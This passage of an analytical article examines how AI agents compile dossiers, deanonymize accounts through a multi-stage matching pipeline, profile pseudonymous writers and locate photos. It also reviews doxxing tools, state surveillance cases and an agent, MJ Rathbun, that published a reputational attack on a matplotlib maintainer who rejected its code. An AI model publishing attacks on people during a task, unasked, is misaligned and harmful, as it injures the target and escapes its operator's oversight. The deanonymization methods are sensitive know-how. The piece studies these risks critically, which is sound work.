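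Long chains of reasoning have a similar problem. To find a home from an anonymous photograph, an agent may have to infer that the account belongs to the target, that the photograph shows the view from the target's window, and that the view matches a certain building. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, the address has about a 73% chance of being right. If a report states the address as confidently as a job title, the reader can't tell that the address is less certain.

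An agent can reduce the risk by looking for independent evidence, and this one evidently did so to some extent. It tested its hypotheses against several sources, and when the researchers planted false clues online about one volunteer, it noticed that somebody was trying to mislead it. But independent confirmation is easiest for facts that many sources record, such as a person's employer. A secret relationship is harder to confirm because it may have left only the two or three traces from which the agent inferred it.

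For this reason, the average error rate of 3% may be too optimistic for the statements that matter most. At that rate, a dossier of 300 statements contains nine errors. If 270 of the statements are routine facts and only 1% of those are false, the other 30 contain about six of the errors, which is an error rate of 21%. The real split is unknown, but IcebergExplorer's accuracy on personality and beliefs varied far more between models than its overall accuracy did. An operator who reads only the scandals is probably reading the least reliable part of the dossier.

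### What it would cost to profile 1,000 people

Cost matters most to someone who wants to investigate many people. The table shows the average costs in the two studies multiplied by 1,000. For the full dossiers, the cost of $2,160 per person is based on the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours and the investigators' rate of $72 an hour.

| Work for 1,000 people | Agent | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
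| A dozen questions each, 55% answered correctly | $16,000 | $284,000 |
| A dozen questions each, 78% answered correctly | $70,000 | Not tested |
| A full dossier each | $100,000 | $2,160,000 |

Investigators would need 30,000 hours to compile the full dossiers, or 15 years of full-time work for one person. An operator could hire 15 people for a year, but any of them might ask what the files were for, refuse the job or later testify about it.

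The cost of hiring an investigator to compile a full dossier is the least certain number in the table, because it depends on guesses by volunteers, most of whom are not investigators. But the agent would be cheaper even if those guesses were far too high. If each dossier took 10 hours, the investigators' bill would fall to $720,000, still seven times the agent's. To match the agent's price of $100, an investigator would have to research and write the whole dossier in 83 minutes, which is not much longer than it takes to read one.

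An operator who needs the dossiers to be accurate must also pay to have them checked. At 300 statements each, 1,000 dossiers would contain about 9,000 false statements, more than 1,100 of them potentially serious. Having an investigator check each dossier for one hour would add $72,000, and an hour is barely enough to check the most important claims. A company that could lose a lawsuit over a false accusation has good reason to pay for this. Someone who only wants to frighten or embarrass people may skip the checking and keep the full saving from using agents.

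The agent's costs also leave out the cost of building it. 爱范儿 reports that the researchers did not release the agent because of the risk of misuse, so nobody else can buy a dossier from it for $100. Suppose that building a similar agent cost $100,000 in programmers' time. Spread over 1,000 targets, this would double the price of each dossier to $200, which is still less than a tenth of the investigators' price. For a single target, hiring an investigator would be far cheaper. Agents would therefore save money mainly for organisations with many targets, unless somebody shares or sells one.

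Keeping the agent private also prevents other researchers from repeating the contest with more investigators and a wider range of volunteers. Others will probably build similar agents before long, since IcebergExplorer ran on ordinary commercial models.

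## Can agents name the person behind an anonymous account or a photograph?

The private investigators and the agent they competed with both started with a name. An agent can also start with an account, interview or photograph that has no name attached and look for the person behind it. Linking a pseudonymous account or an anonymized text to a real person is called deanonymization. Paleka and colleagues' agent sometimes did this incidentally, connecting volunteers to their anonymous accounts, but Lermen and colleagues studied it directly and in much more detail.

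### Searching the open web

Researchers can't score an agent on anonymous accounts without knowing who owns them, and finding out would mean unmasking strangers. Lermen and colleagues instead used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed anything that pointed directly to the user, such as the user's name, personal website and code repositories. It left in universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agent then had to identify each person from the summary by searching the web.

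It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, but only 9 of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn page in a careers forum, with one wrong answer. Many of the careers posts discussed software engineering in general terms and mentioned no employer or project that would distinguish one engineer from another.

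Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on text that really was anonymous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published 125 interviews in which scientists described how they use AI, after redacting some of the details that might identify them. The computer scientist Tianshi Li had already tried to identify the scientists in 24 of these interviews, and named six by matching their projects to published papers. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on 33 interviews, chosen because the scientists had talked about their past research. The agent proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine of them correct and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted those people's academic profiles. They had no list of the real names to check against, and they warn that the result depends on their manual verification.

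The agent succeeded on 9 of the 125 interviews, or about 7%, but it never attempted 92 of them. Its success rate on the 33 it attempted was 27%. Its 22 non-answers included refusals, which a less cautious model might not have given.

A larger follow-up, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), gives the sceptics more support. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of them with people outside science, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They then had a language model write 822 artificial interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about themselves. The interviews used facts from those pages and hinted at the identifying details. The best five of the 15 model set-ups tested each named 47% to 48% of these people.

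The choice of people probably explains much of the gap. Everyone in the artificial set had sought some publicity, and the clues in each interview came from pages that an agent might find. A real interviewee may describe a job that has left no trace online. The artificial interviews could still contain more searchable facts than usual even though human readers could not tell them from real ones. The 48% figure therefore seems a fair guide for people with a public profile. For ordinary employees, 3.4% is probably closer, although it leaves out any correct matches that Wen and Li could not verify.

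Individual answers can be useful even when the success rate is low. The models gave a confidence level for each guess, and for six of the set-ups, keeping only the confident guesses raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An operator who would accept any victim can therefore discard the doubtful names and use the rest, though one who wants to expose a particular person may get no answer.

### Matching accounts in four stages

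A web agent depends on a search engine whose workings researchers can't see, so Lermen and colleagues also built a pipeline that searches a fixed pool of candidates. They modelled it on the Netflix Prize attack of 2008. Netflix had released film ratings without its customers' names, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of them to public IMDb profiles. Their method compared ratings and dates, and gave more weight to films that few people had rated. It needed data already in tables, but people reveal most things about themselves in ordinary sentences.

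The new pipeline therefore starts by having a language model read an account's posts and list lasting, distinctive details about the author. In one invented example, the author is a paediatric nurse in a small Canadian city who keeps ball pythons, brews mead and plays roller derby.

The pipeline then searches for candidates with similar descriptions, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lermen and colleagues compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

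cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when each is treated as an arrow, so only the arrows' directions affect the similarity. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but comparing one account with tens of thousands of others still takes little computation.

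This search produces a good shortlist but often ranks the wrong person first. In one Reddit test, the true match ranked first for about 60% of accounts and in the top 15 for about 80%. A language model therefore reasons about the shortlisted candidates and picks the most likely one. For example, if three candidates reviewed the same film as the target but only one praised the same actor in the same rooftop scene, that candidate is the best guess. In two of the tests, a more capable model then checked the choice.

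Finally, the pipeline gives each proposed match a confidence score and reports only matches that score above a threshold, which sets the balance between precision and recall. In one test, the scores came from pairwise comparisons, in which a small model repeatedly judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible.

### Results on three sets of accounts

The first test matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, again using people who had publicly linked the two themselves. For the other two tests, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit account's history in two and treated the halves as separate accounts. One test divided film fans' posts between a general film forum and five specialised ones. The other divided users' comments by date, with a year's gap in the middle, and added 5,000 decoys to the pool. The last column shows the researchers' adaptation of the Netflix method.

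| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 54% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Film fans across forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users over time | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

The headline recall of up to 68% matches the best results, which were 67.3% for Reddit users over time and 68.3% for Hacker News when the researchers cut the pool to 1,000 accounts. Recall was much lower in the film test because the pipeline could use only film reviews, and almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both halves. It was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users with ten or more films in common. Someone who uses an account for only one subject, and says little about it, seems fairly hard to match.

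The constructed pairs are the main weakness of these tests. People who link their Hacker News account to their real name are not trying to hide. They presumably write more freely about their work than someone with a secret to protect, and deleting their names afterwards doesn't change that. The two halves of a Reddit account are also more alike than a person's official and secret accounts would be. Lermen and colleagues accept that real-world recall may be lower for these reasons. None of the tests measured how the pipeline performs against people who plant false details or deliberately change how they write.

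The Netflix method may have scored near zero partly because Lermen and colleagues had to adapt it to data such as job histories and lists of forums. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with language-model agents on the original Netflix ratings. Each method had to find one customer among 1,000 from a few ratings with altered scores and dates. With eight ratings, the Netflix method succeeded about 98% of the time and a GPT-5 agent 99%. With only two, the Netflix method succeeded 56% to 60% of the time, GPT-5 79% and Claude 4.5 53%. Language models therefore add little when the data are plentiful and already in tables, and their big advantage is that they can use ordinary writing.

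Ko and colleagues also revisited search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They picked 40 histories in which users repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and an agent with web access found 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate. A random sample would surely have produced a lower rate. But a search history linked to a name may reveal illnesses, debts and family crises that the person never posted anywhere.

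An agent may identify someone even when the operator doesn't ask for a name. Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 two sets of records in each of 20 artificial cases and asked only for ordinary analysis. The model still linked the right individual in 16 of the cases.

### Searching a million candidates

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target, so recall falls as the pool grows. For the Hacker News test, Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results at 90% precision, where *N* is the number of candidates:

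recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*)

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with every tenfold increase in the candidate pool. For a million candidates, log₁₀(*N*) is 6, so the formula predicts 45% recall. A similar calculation for Reddit users over time gives about 35%.

The first prediction is a fairly modest extrapolation, since a million accounts is only 11 times the 89,000 the researchers had already tested. The Reddit prediction is less reliable because it extends a line through three pool sizes, the largest of them 10,000, and Lermen and colleagues call it coarse. They also predict 27% for Hacker News with 100 million candidates, but that is more than a thousand times the largest pool they tested.

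Daniel Paleka, who worked on both this study and the one with private investigators, told CyberScoop that insurers and background-check companies would probably be very interested in matching on this scale.

### When most accounts have no match

All the results in the table assume that every target has a true match in the pool. For 10,000 such accounts, 68% recall at 90% precision would mean 6,800 correct names and about 756 wrong ones.

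In practice, many accounts will belong to people who aren't in the pool at all. Any name the pipeline gives for one of them is wrong, so these accounts can add errors but never correct answers. Lermen and colleagues express this as:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, *R* is recall, *M* is the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong name, and *F* is the share of unmatchable accounts that get any name. In the example, *R* is 68% and *M* is 7.56%. The table also uses an assumed *F* of 5%, purely for illustration.

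| Accounts with a match, out of 10,000 | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,800 | 756 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 3,400 | 628 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 680 | 526 | 56% |
| 100 | 68 | 503 | 12% |

The pipeline is equally good in every row, but in the last one it wrongly names about seven people for every account holder it finds. An operator seldom knows which row applies. For instance, an employer trying to identify an anonymous critic may search a list of current staff when the critic left years ago.

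The operator can raise the threshold, which reduces recall but also makes the pipeline less likely to name somebody when no match exists. Lermen and colleagues conclude that this would allow at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That seems too optimistic. By their formula, such precision would require the pipeline to wrongly name no more than about one in a million accounts that have no match, and they tested only about 5,000 such accounts. Even if it named none of those, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%. Their test can support 90% precision at that recall only if roughly 6% or more of the accounts have a match.

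### Building a profile from pseudonymous posts

An agent that can't name an account's owner may still describe the person in detail. In 2024, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from what people write online. Their method gave a model all of a person's text at once and asked it to choose a value for each attribute on a list. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, extended this with AutoProfiler, which collects the posts itself and can infer attributes nobody listed in advance.

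AutoProfiler divides the work among four agents. The Strategist decides what to do next, and the Retriever downloads posts in batches of ten. The Extractor infers attributes from them, noting its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The Summarizer merges the new attributes into the profile and removes duplicates and contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts are left. In one example, the system infers the writer's height from a comment that a small sports car would be a tight fit.

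Du and colleagues ran the system on 250 very active Reddit users and obtained an average of 86 attributes for each. More than half of the attributes were sensitive, such as health problems or family troubles. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted every one with a confidence score of 4 or 5. But they didn't know who the users were, so they could judge only whether the posts supported an inference. If a user had lied about being a doctor, that attribute would have counted as correct.

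Tests with known answers gave lower scores. On Twitter accounts whose owners were public, 82% to 91% of the inferred attributes were correct, depending on the model and the group of users. On 300 artificial users, AutoProfiler running on GPT-4 was right about income 76% of the time and occupation 95% of the time. With the same model, the method of Staab and colleagues scored 67% on income and 74% on occupation.

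AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds per Twitter user and cost $0.59, compared with an hour and $30 for a person doing the same work. The human figures are rough, because the researchers timed themselves and assumed a wage of $30 an hour. Profiling the study's Reddit users would take longer and cost more for both the software and a person, because they had written about 14 times as many words on average as the Twitter users.

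Du and colleagues deliberately gave AutoProfiler no tool for finding names. To test whether its profiles could still identify someone, they took the ten Reddit users who seemed easiest to identify and entered the inferred attributes into LinkedIn's search filters by hand. This left between one and five candidates for each user, compared with between 37 and 89 using attributes inferred by Staab and colleagues' method. Only one user matched a single profile, and it could belong to someone else, since the user may not be on LinkedIn. In a separate check on a few users from each activity level, those with under 300 comments had about 88 possible matches, compared with 10 for those with over 800.

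Du and colleagues report that people who share sensitive information tend to avoid identifying details. This result is less reassuring than it appears, because the researchers ranked ten types of attribute for sensitivity and for identifiability, and the second ranking is almost the reverse of the first. Secrets, for example, score 10 for sensitivity and 1 for identifiability. Someone who posts mostly about one type of attribute will therefore score high on one scale and low on the other, whether or not they are being careful.

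### Recognising an author's style

Some models can name a writer without searching for anything. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her when she gave it passages from her unpublished drafts and asked who wrote them. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), 125 words of a political column were enough, although she had logged out and was using incognito mode. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes her as saying that ChatGPT and Gemini each attributed the column to a different writer, but that both Claude and ChatGPT identified her from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

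Piper thinks the danger is currently greatest for people who write anonymously and have also published a lot under their own names. Less published writing may be enough. Stevens, a self-described very minor internet personality, repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are*, and Claude succeeded again. These are anecdotes, and people whom a model fails to recognise have less reason to write about it. The subject of a text may also help a model identify the writer as much as its style does, because only a limited number of people write columns about a particular area of politics.

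Models also rely partly on memory in the interview tests. In Wen and Li's study, three open-weight models named between 15% and 28% of the people without web search. Search mostly increased how often the models named someone confidently. One of them, Kimi K3, gave a confident name for 39% of the interviews with search and 12% without it, and over 93% of its confident names were right even without search.

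### Searching by face

An agent can use a photograph of a face to find the name it needs to start a dossier. Face-search software works much like the text search described above. A model turns each face into an embedding, and the software looks for the closest embeddings in its collection. The results lead to web pages where similar faces appear, and those pages often include a name.

In September 2026, WIRED reported that Clearview AI, which sells face search to law enforcement, was testing a prototype called InquiryIQ. The tool takes the result of a face search and looks online for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, according to Gulf News' summary of the report, *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*,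 calls this "identity intelligence". Clearview's collection holds more than 70 billion public images, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI Biometrics News*. The company describes InquiryIQ as an assistant for analysts and argues that it could keep a clearer record of how an investigator found each piece of information. It says that people would have to verify the results and that it has not released the tool to police.

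Verifying a photograph match would be difficult. If the software wrongly accepted a stranger's photograph only once in a billion comparisons, a search of 70 billion images would still return about 70 wrong ones. If the agent follows one of these to a name, it may compile an accurate dossier on the wrong person. As with the two men who shared a name, checking the other facts would not reveal the mistake. An analyst would need to return to the two photographs and look for separate evidence that they show the same person.

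Private individuals can buy similar searches. The companies that sell them also hold large collections of photographs, which can leak. Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people's faces* (2026) reports that one people-search service, ClarityCheck, left exposed a database of more than nine million image files.

### Locating a photograph

A photograph without a face in it can still show where somebody lives or works. The easiest case is a file whose hidden camera data includes coordinates. Many websites delete this data from uploaded pictures, but some copies keep it. If there are no coordinates, an agent can look for clues in the scene. The language on a shop sign may suggest a country, a phone number on a van may narrow that to a region, and the agent can compare the remaining details with maps and street photographs. A distinctive skyline is much easier to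 place than a living room.

Knowing a location also makes an anonymous account easier to match. Suppose the operator is searching a pool of a million people, and a photograph suggests that the account's owner lives in a town of 50,000. By the formula for the Hacker News test, cutting the pool to 50,000 would raise recall from 45% to about 57%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people in one town have more in common than 50,000 people chosen at random. And if the owner took the photograph on holiday, the smaller pool would leave out the right person, so any name the agent gave would be wrong.

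## Have agents already been used to dox or attack people?

Members of at least one harassment forum have built AI tools for doxxing. In a separate case, an agent published an attack on a man who had rejected its work, apparently without being told to. OpenAI has also caught people with links to the Chinese state using AI to help monitor and harass critics. The documented cases are few, and they differ a lot in how much of the work an AI did.

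### Doxxing tools on a harassment forum

Users of Soyjak Party, a forum where people post pictures and text anonymously, organise harassment campaigns, mostly against private individuals. Researchers at Open Measures, a company that sells monitoring of fringe websites, reported in July 2026 that users had discussed at least three AI doxxing tools on the forum since October 2025. *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* summarises the findings.

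Antipov reports that the developers connected existing language models to search services and collections of leaked data rather than training their own models. A user enters a name or another starting detail, and the tool looks for e-mail addresses, accounts, IP addresses and locations. The developer of the earliest tool shared it with other forum users and asked them to report faults and suggest improvements. These users tried it on real targets, and the developer gradually added the features they wanted.

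In March 2026, a developer on the board advertised a tool as a fully autonomous doxxing agent, saying that a single request would produce a complete dossier with almost no human help. The tool prompted a language model to act as a private detective. Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private people.

The four reports show that people on the forum used such tools against real targets, but the description "fully autonomous" comes from someone promoting the product. Nobody has measured the precision or recall of these tools. Forum users warned one another that the models might invent details or mix people up, though that risk may not discourage people who mainly want someone to harass.

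Leaked data also makes the task different from those in the published studies. The San Diego researchers excluded leaks from their pipeline, so it had to find and interpret scattered public pages. A leaked customer record may connect an e-mail address with a name and a birthday, which leaves less for a model to infer. Such records are often incomplete or out of date, but Open Measures found Soyjak Party users combining old fragments to identify and attack new targets. These fragments included birthdays, relatives and rough locations from IP addresses.

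A skilled doxxer could do the same by hand. The main effect of the tools is probably to let people without that skill dox others and to let skilled doxxers look up more targets.

It is less clear how far the tools have spread. Open Measures found mentions of them on Kiwi Farms, another forum known for harassment, and in a Discord channel. Antipov concludes that the technology has already left Soyjak Party, but in September Open Measures wrote that AI doxxing was still "largely limited" to that site. A mention on another forum is much weaker evidence than a finished report. Open Measures has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, so its statement that the spread is limited deserves some weight.

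Harassers can also use services built for other purposes. 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* describes a website that collects a person's YouTube comments and has an AI guess where the person lives, which languages they speak and what their politics are. The developer says the service is for police, but anyone can sign up. General chatbots may sometimes be enough. Sherman's *Dear Chatbots* (2026) notes that Grok gave journalists the home addresses of ordinary people. These examples show that such tools are easy to get, but not that anyone has used them in an attack.

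### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers review changes that other people propose and decide which to accept. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. It was responding to a request labelled as a good first task, according to the programmer Simon Willison's summary, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026).

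Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, as PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains. The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog, in which it named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". It argued that nothing was wrong with the code and that he had simply decided to exclude AI agents.

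This was a reputational attack rather than doxxing. Its central claim, that the request had been rejected, was true and easy to check because the request was public. The agent added claims about Shambaugh's motives and what he describes as obvious factual errors. A reader who confirmed the rejection might then have believed the rest.

The agent later published an apology but left the original article online. The code request, the attack and the apology came within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, according to Shambaugh's blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

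Ars Technica then added another falsehood by publishing a story with quotes Shambaugh never said. It withdrew the story, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports. In his second post, Shambaugh worried that such fabrications become part of a lasting public record. An agent compiling a dossier on him could now find the original accusations on one site and copies of the false quotes on others, and might treat them as independent sources.

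### What the operator had told the agent

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through online accounts and keep working unattended. The operator had told it to check regularly for replies to its proposals and to blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

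The operator says they supervised the agent day to day with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator says that after the agent reported that the article had annoyed people, their only guidance was "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

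The operator also released the agent's "soul" document, a text file that describes its personality. An OpenClaw agent reads this file at the start of each session and may edit it. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when it was right. It also prohibited leaking private information and, in cruder words, behaving badly towards people.

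The file did not mention attacking anyone, and Shambaugh points out that it contained no jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. Many people might write something similar because they find polite assistants irritating. If the operator's account is true, an ordinary configuration and an absent supervisor were enough to produce the attack, despite the rule about decent behaviour.

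### Did the agent act on its own?

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave each a probability.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's estimate | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without direction | 75% | Speed and style of the writing, the operator's account, the later apology |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send instructions at any time and gave only a half-hearted apology |
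| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | People often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

The evidence against a human author is strong. The agent produced long posts one after another, faster than a person could have researched and written them, and the posts have the usual features of AI prose. The operator's own statement, by contrast, contains spelling mistakes and wanders between subjects. It also uses curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones.

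But this evidence does little to decide between the other two explanations, because an agent would have written the article in either case. The main evidence on that question is the account of the operator, who had a reason to play down any involvement. The soul document on the agent's blog is much the same as the one the operator published, but the operator could upload to that blog, so the match isn't independent confirmation. Full activity logs might settle the question, but the operator had switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies saw everything the agent did.

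One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that the attack's tone was too different from the agent's earlier posts, and suspected that a person was role-playing through it. But the agent attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. Shambaugh's estimate of 75% seems reasonable, though someone who trusted the operator less could defend a much lower figure.

It is also unclear who wrote the soul document. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, while others read like AI writing, and the standard OpenClaw file encourages an agent to revise it. The operator doesn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines, the agent changed or added others, and nobody paid much attention to the result.

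Shambaugh argues that the degree of autonomy makes little difference to potential victims, because if an agent can do this by accident, someone could easily make it do so on purpose. That is right about the harm, but autonomy affects which safeguards could work. Requiring a person to approve each post about a named individual might stop an attack that no operator intended, but banning malicious operators would not.

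So far, agents acting without close direction have mostly been a nuisance, at least to the journalists they e-mail. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes a message from a self-described agent disputing an article by 404 Media. Its operator had reportedly told it to earn money and spent $147.17 on computing. The agent had earned nothing and apparently considered this newsworthy. Another message offered a $399 audit after its sender had checked how the site treated AI crawlers. Koebler could not be sure that agents had sent these e-mails. If they did, they chose people to contact while pursuing goals unrelated to those people. Shambaugh's attacker had similarly been trying to fix software.

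### State profiling of critics and journalists

OpenAI found its state-linked cases largely because the people involved asked ChatGPT for help with office work. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, whose users asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a surveillance tool and debug its code. According to the pitches, the tool collected posts and comments from platforms including X, Facebook and Telegram. It searched them for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights protests, and sent its findings to the Chinese authorities.

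The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that those findings had gone to recipients including Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify these claims, and people who write sales pitches have reason to exaggerate. It also could not tell whether anyone had used the code.

The tool apparently did not run on OpenAI's models. Its code most often referred to a small version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI could therefore ban the accounts but could not turn off the tool or see whom it was monitoring.

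A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a larger operation. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", the reports' term for campaigns to silence critics in China and abroad. One status report described 300 operators in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user referred to more than 100 tactics, including flooding discussions with irrelevant posts, filing false complaints against dissidents' accounts and putting pressure on their families.

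The user described a doxxing website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents to put psychological pressure on them. OpenAI found a site whose logo matched the unusual name in the user's description. It had already linked that site to a Chinese influence campaign in May 2024. The user also described spreading a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone to persuade people that a dissident had died. OpenAI found that such material had circulated in August 2023.

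These matches make the user's account more credible, but they don't show that AI compiled the information on the website. The site was already online in 2024, before agents could do this work well. US prosecutors had accused Chinese officers in 2023 of a harassment campaign that included doxxing a dissident, so the practice didn't depend on agents. The user said that the teams used AI for monitoring and profiling, mostly with Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this either.

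The results seem to have varied. The user reported that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. But of more than 50,000 posts that one unit made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. Shares may be a poor measure of harassment, though, because a threatening post can succeed even if only its target reads it.

The same OpenAI report describes a separate group of accounts, also probably in China, that asked ChatGPT about hosts at the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, including their past interviews and the subjects that interested them. The group also drafted e-mails offering paid consulting work to American officials and policy analysts. For one e-mail, a user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and told the model to use the person's background to make the offer more appealing. OpenAI thought the group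 might be trying to recruit sources. It could not tell whether the group had sent the e-mails, and found no sign that anyone had replied.

People still did much of the work in these operations, including choosing the targets and typing the requests, and the largest operation reportedly employed hundreds of staff. None of the cases is good evidence that a state has given an agent a list of names and received finished dossiers. Police may gain less from easily compiled dossiers than a private harasser does, because they already have official records and can question people. AI probably helps police more with critics abroad, who write in several languages and on platforms the police don't control.

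Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers increasingly used AI to speed up reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target before an attack. Reconnaissance can target a company's computers as well as its employees, so this finding doesn't show how many individuals the attackers profiled.

### Why there is no reliable count

On 14 November 2026, J. Nathan Matias, a Cornell University researcher who studies online communities, asked on Mastodon for examples of agents used in harassment and intimidation. Matias (2026) expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common, and wanted to know whether anyone was collecting them. He linked to Shambaugh's case, by then nine months old, as his example.

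The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the attack on Shambaugh as Incident 1373 and attaches six reports to it. The entry, which includes AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), says that the agent "allegedly" published the article. Because the catalogue depends on someone noticing an event, recognising that AI was involved and submitting a report, it can show that something has happened, and often how, but the number of entries is not an estimate of how often it happens.

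Agents used for doxxing are especially easy to miss. A victim sees the published address and the threats that follow but usually can't tell whether the doxxer used an agent, a people-search site or a tip from a former friend. Shambaugh knew because his attacker presented itself as an AI, and Open Measures knew because harassers discussed their tools on a public forum. A stalker who runs an agent and tells nobody would leave neither kind of evidence, and victims of extortion have an added reason to keep quiet.

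Some reports are also not detailed enough to classify. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog wrote that a stalker had given about 300 bots the commenter's personal information and set them to post insults, which forced the commenter to close whole accounts. This may well be true, but the comment doesn't establish who ran the bots, whether they used language models or how the stalker obtained the information.

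AI companies have better records, but each sees only the use of its own models. Both of OpenAI's cases involving surveillance of dissidents included references to open-weight models that no company supervises. The companies also choose what to investigate and publish, so a rise in published cases could reflect more abuse or more thorough investigation.

Researchers can sometimes estimate a hidden total by comparing two incomplete lists. If the lists contain *a* and *b* cases, and *m* cases appear on both, the estimated total is:

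*N* ≈ *ab* / *m*

Suppose one list has 40 cases, another has 30, and six appear on both. The second list includes six of the first list's 40 cases, or 15%. If it also includes 15% of all cases, its 30 entries imply a total of about 200. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

The method works only if being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. The available sources fall far short of that condition. Open Measures watches fringe forums and OpenAI watches its own accounts, so their lists might share no cases even if thousands existed. Then *m* would be zero and the formula would give no estimate.

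A better start would be to survey a random sample of people who had recently been doxxed and try to trace how the attackers got the information. Many attempts would fail, and the survey would miss people whose dossiers were never published. But it would at least give researchers a total against which to count the cases involving agents, which no number of news stories can provide.

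## How is personal information turned into blackmail and coercion?

A blackmailer needs a damaging fact, a believable threat to reveal it, a way to reach the victim and a way to collect. A dossier often supplies the fact and the contact details, but the blackmailer still has to make the threat believable and find a way to collect.

According to IANS's *Cyber extortionist arrested for blackmailing women using AI-morphed images* (2026), a man in Delhi allegedly sent a young woman an AI-altered image over WhatsApp, moved the conversation to Snapchat and demanded 30,000 rupees to delete the image. Her family paid by QR code. Months later he demanded more, and she paid another 10,000 rupees. He kept asking for money and pressed her for the contact details of other young women. She refused and eventually went to the police, who arrested him.

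The "fact" in this case was fake. A blackmailer who can make a convincing picture doesn't need to find a real secret, so faking one is an alternative to using an agent to compile a dossier, and it requires almost no research.

Coercion doesn't always involve a demand for money. For example, an OpenAI user described a doxxing website meant to frighten Chinese dissidents into silence.

### What agents make cheaper

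| Requirement | What an agent can do cheaply | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
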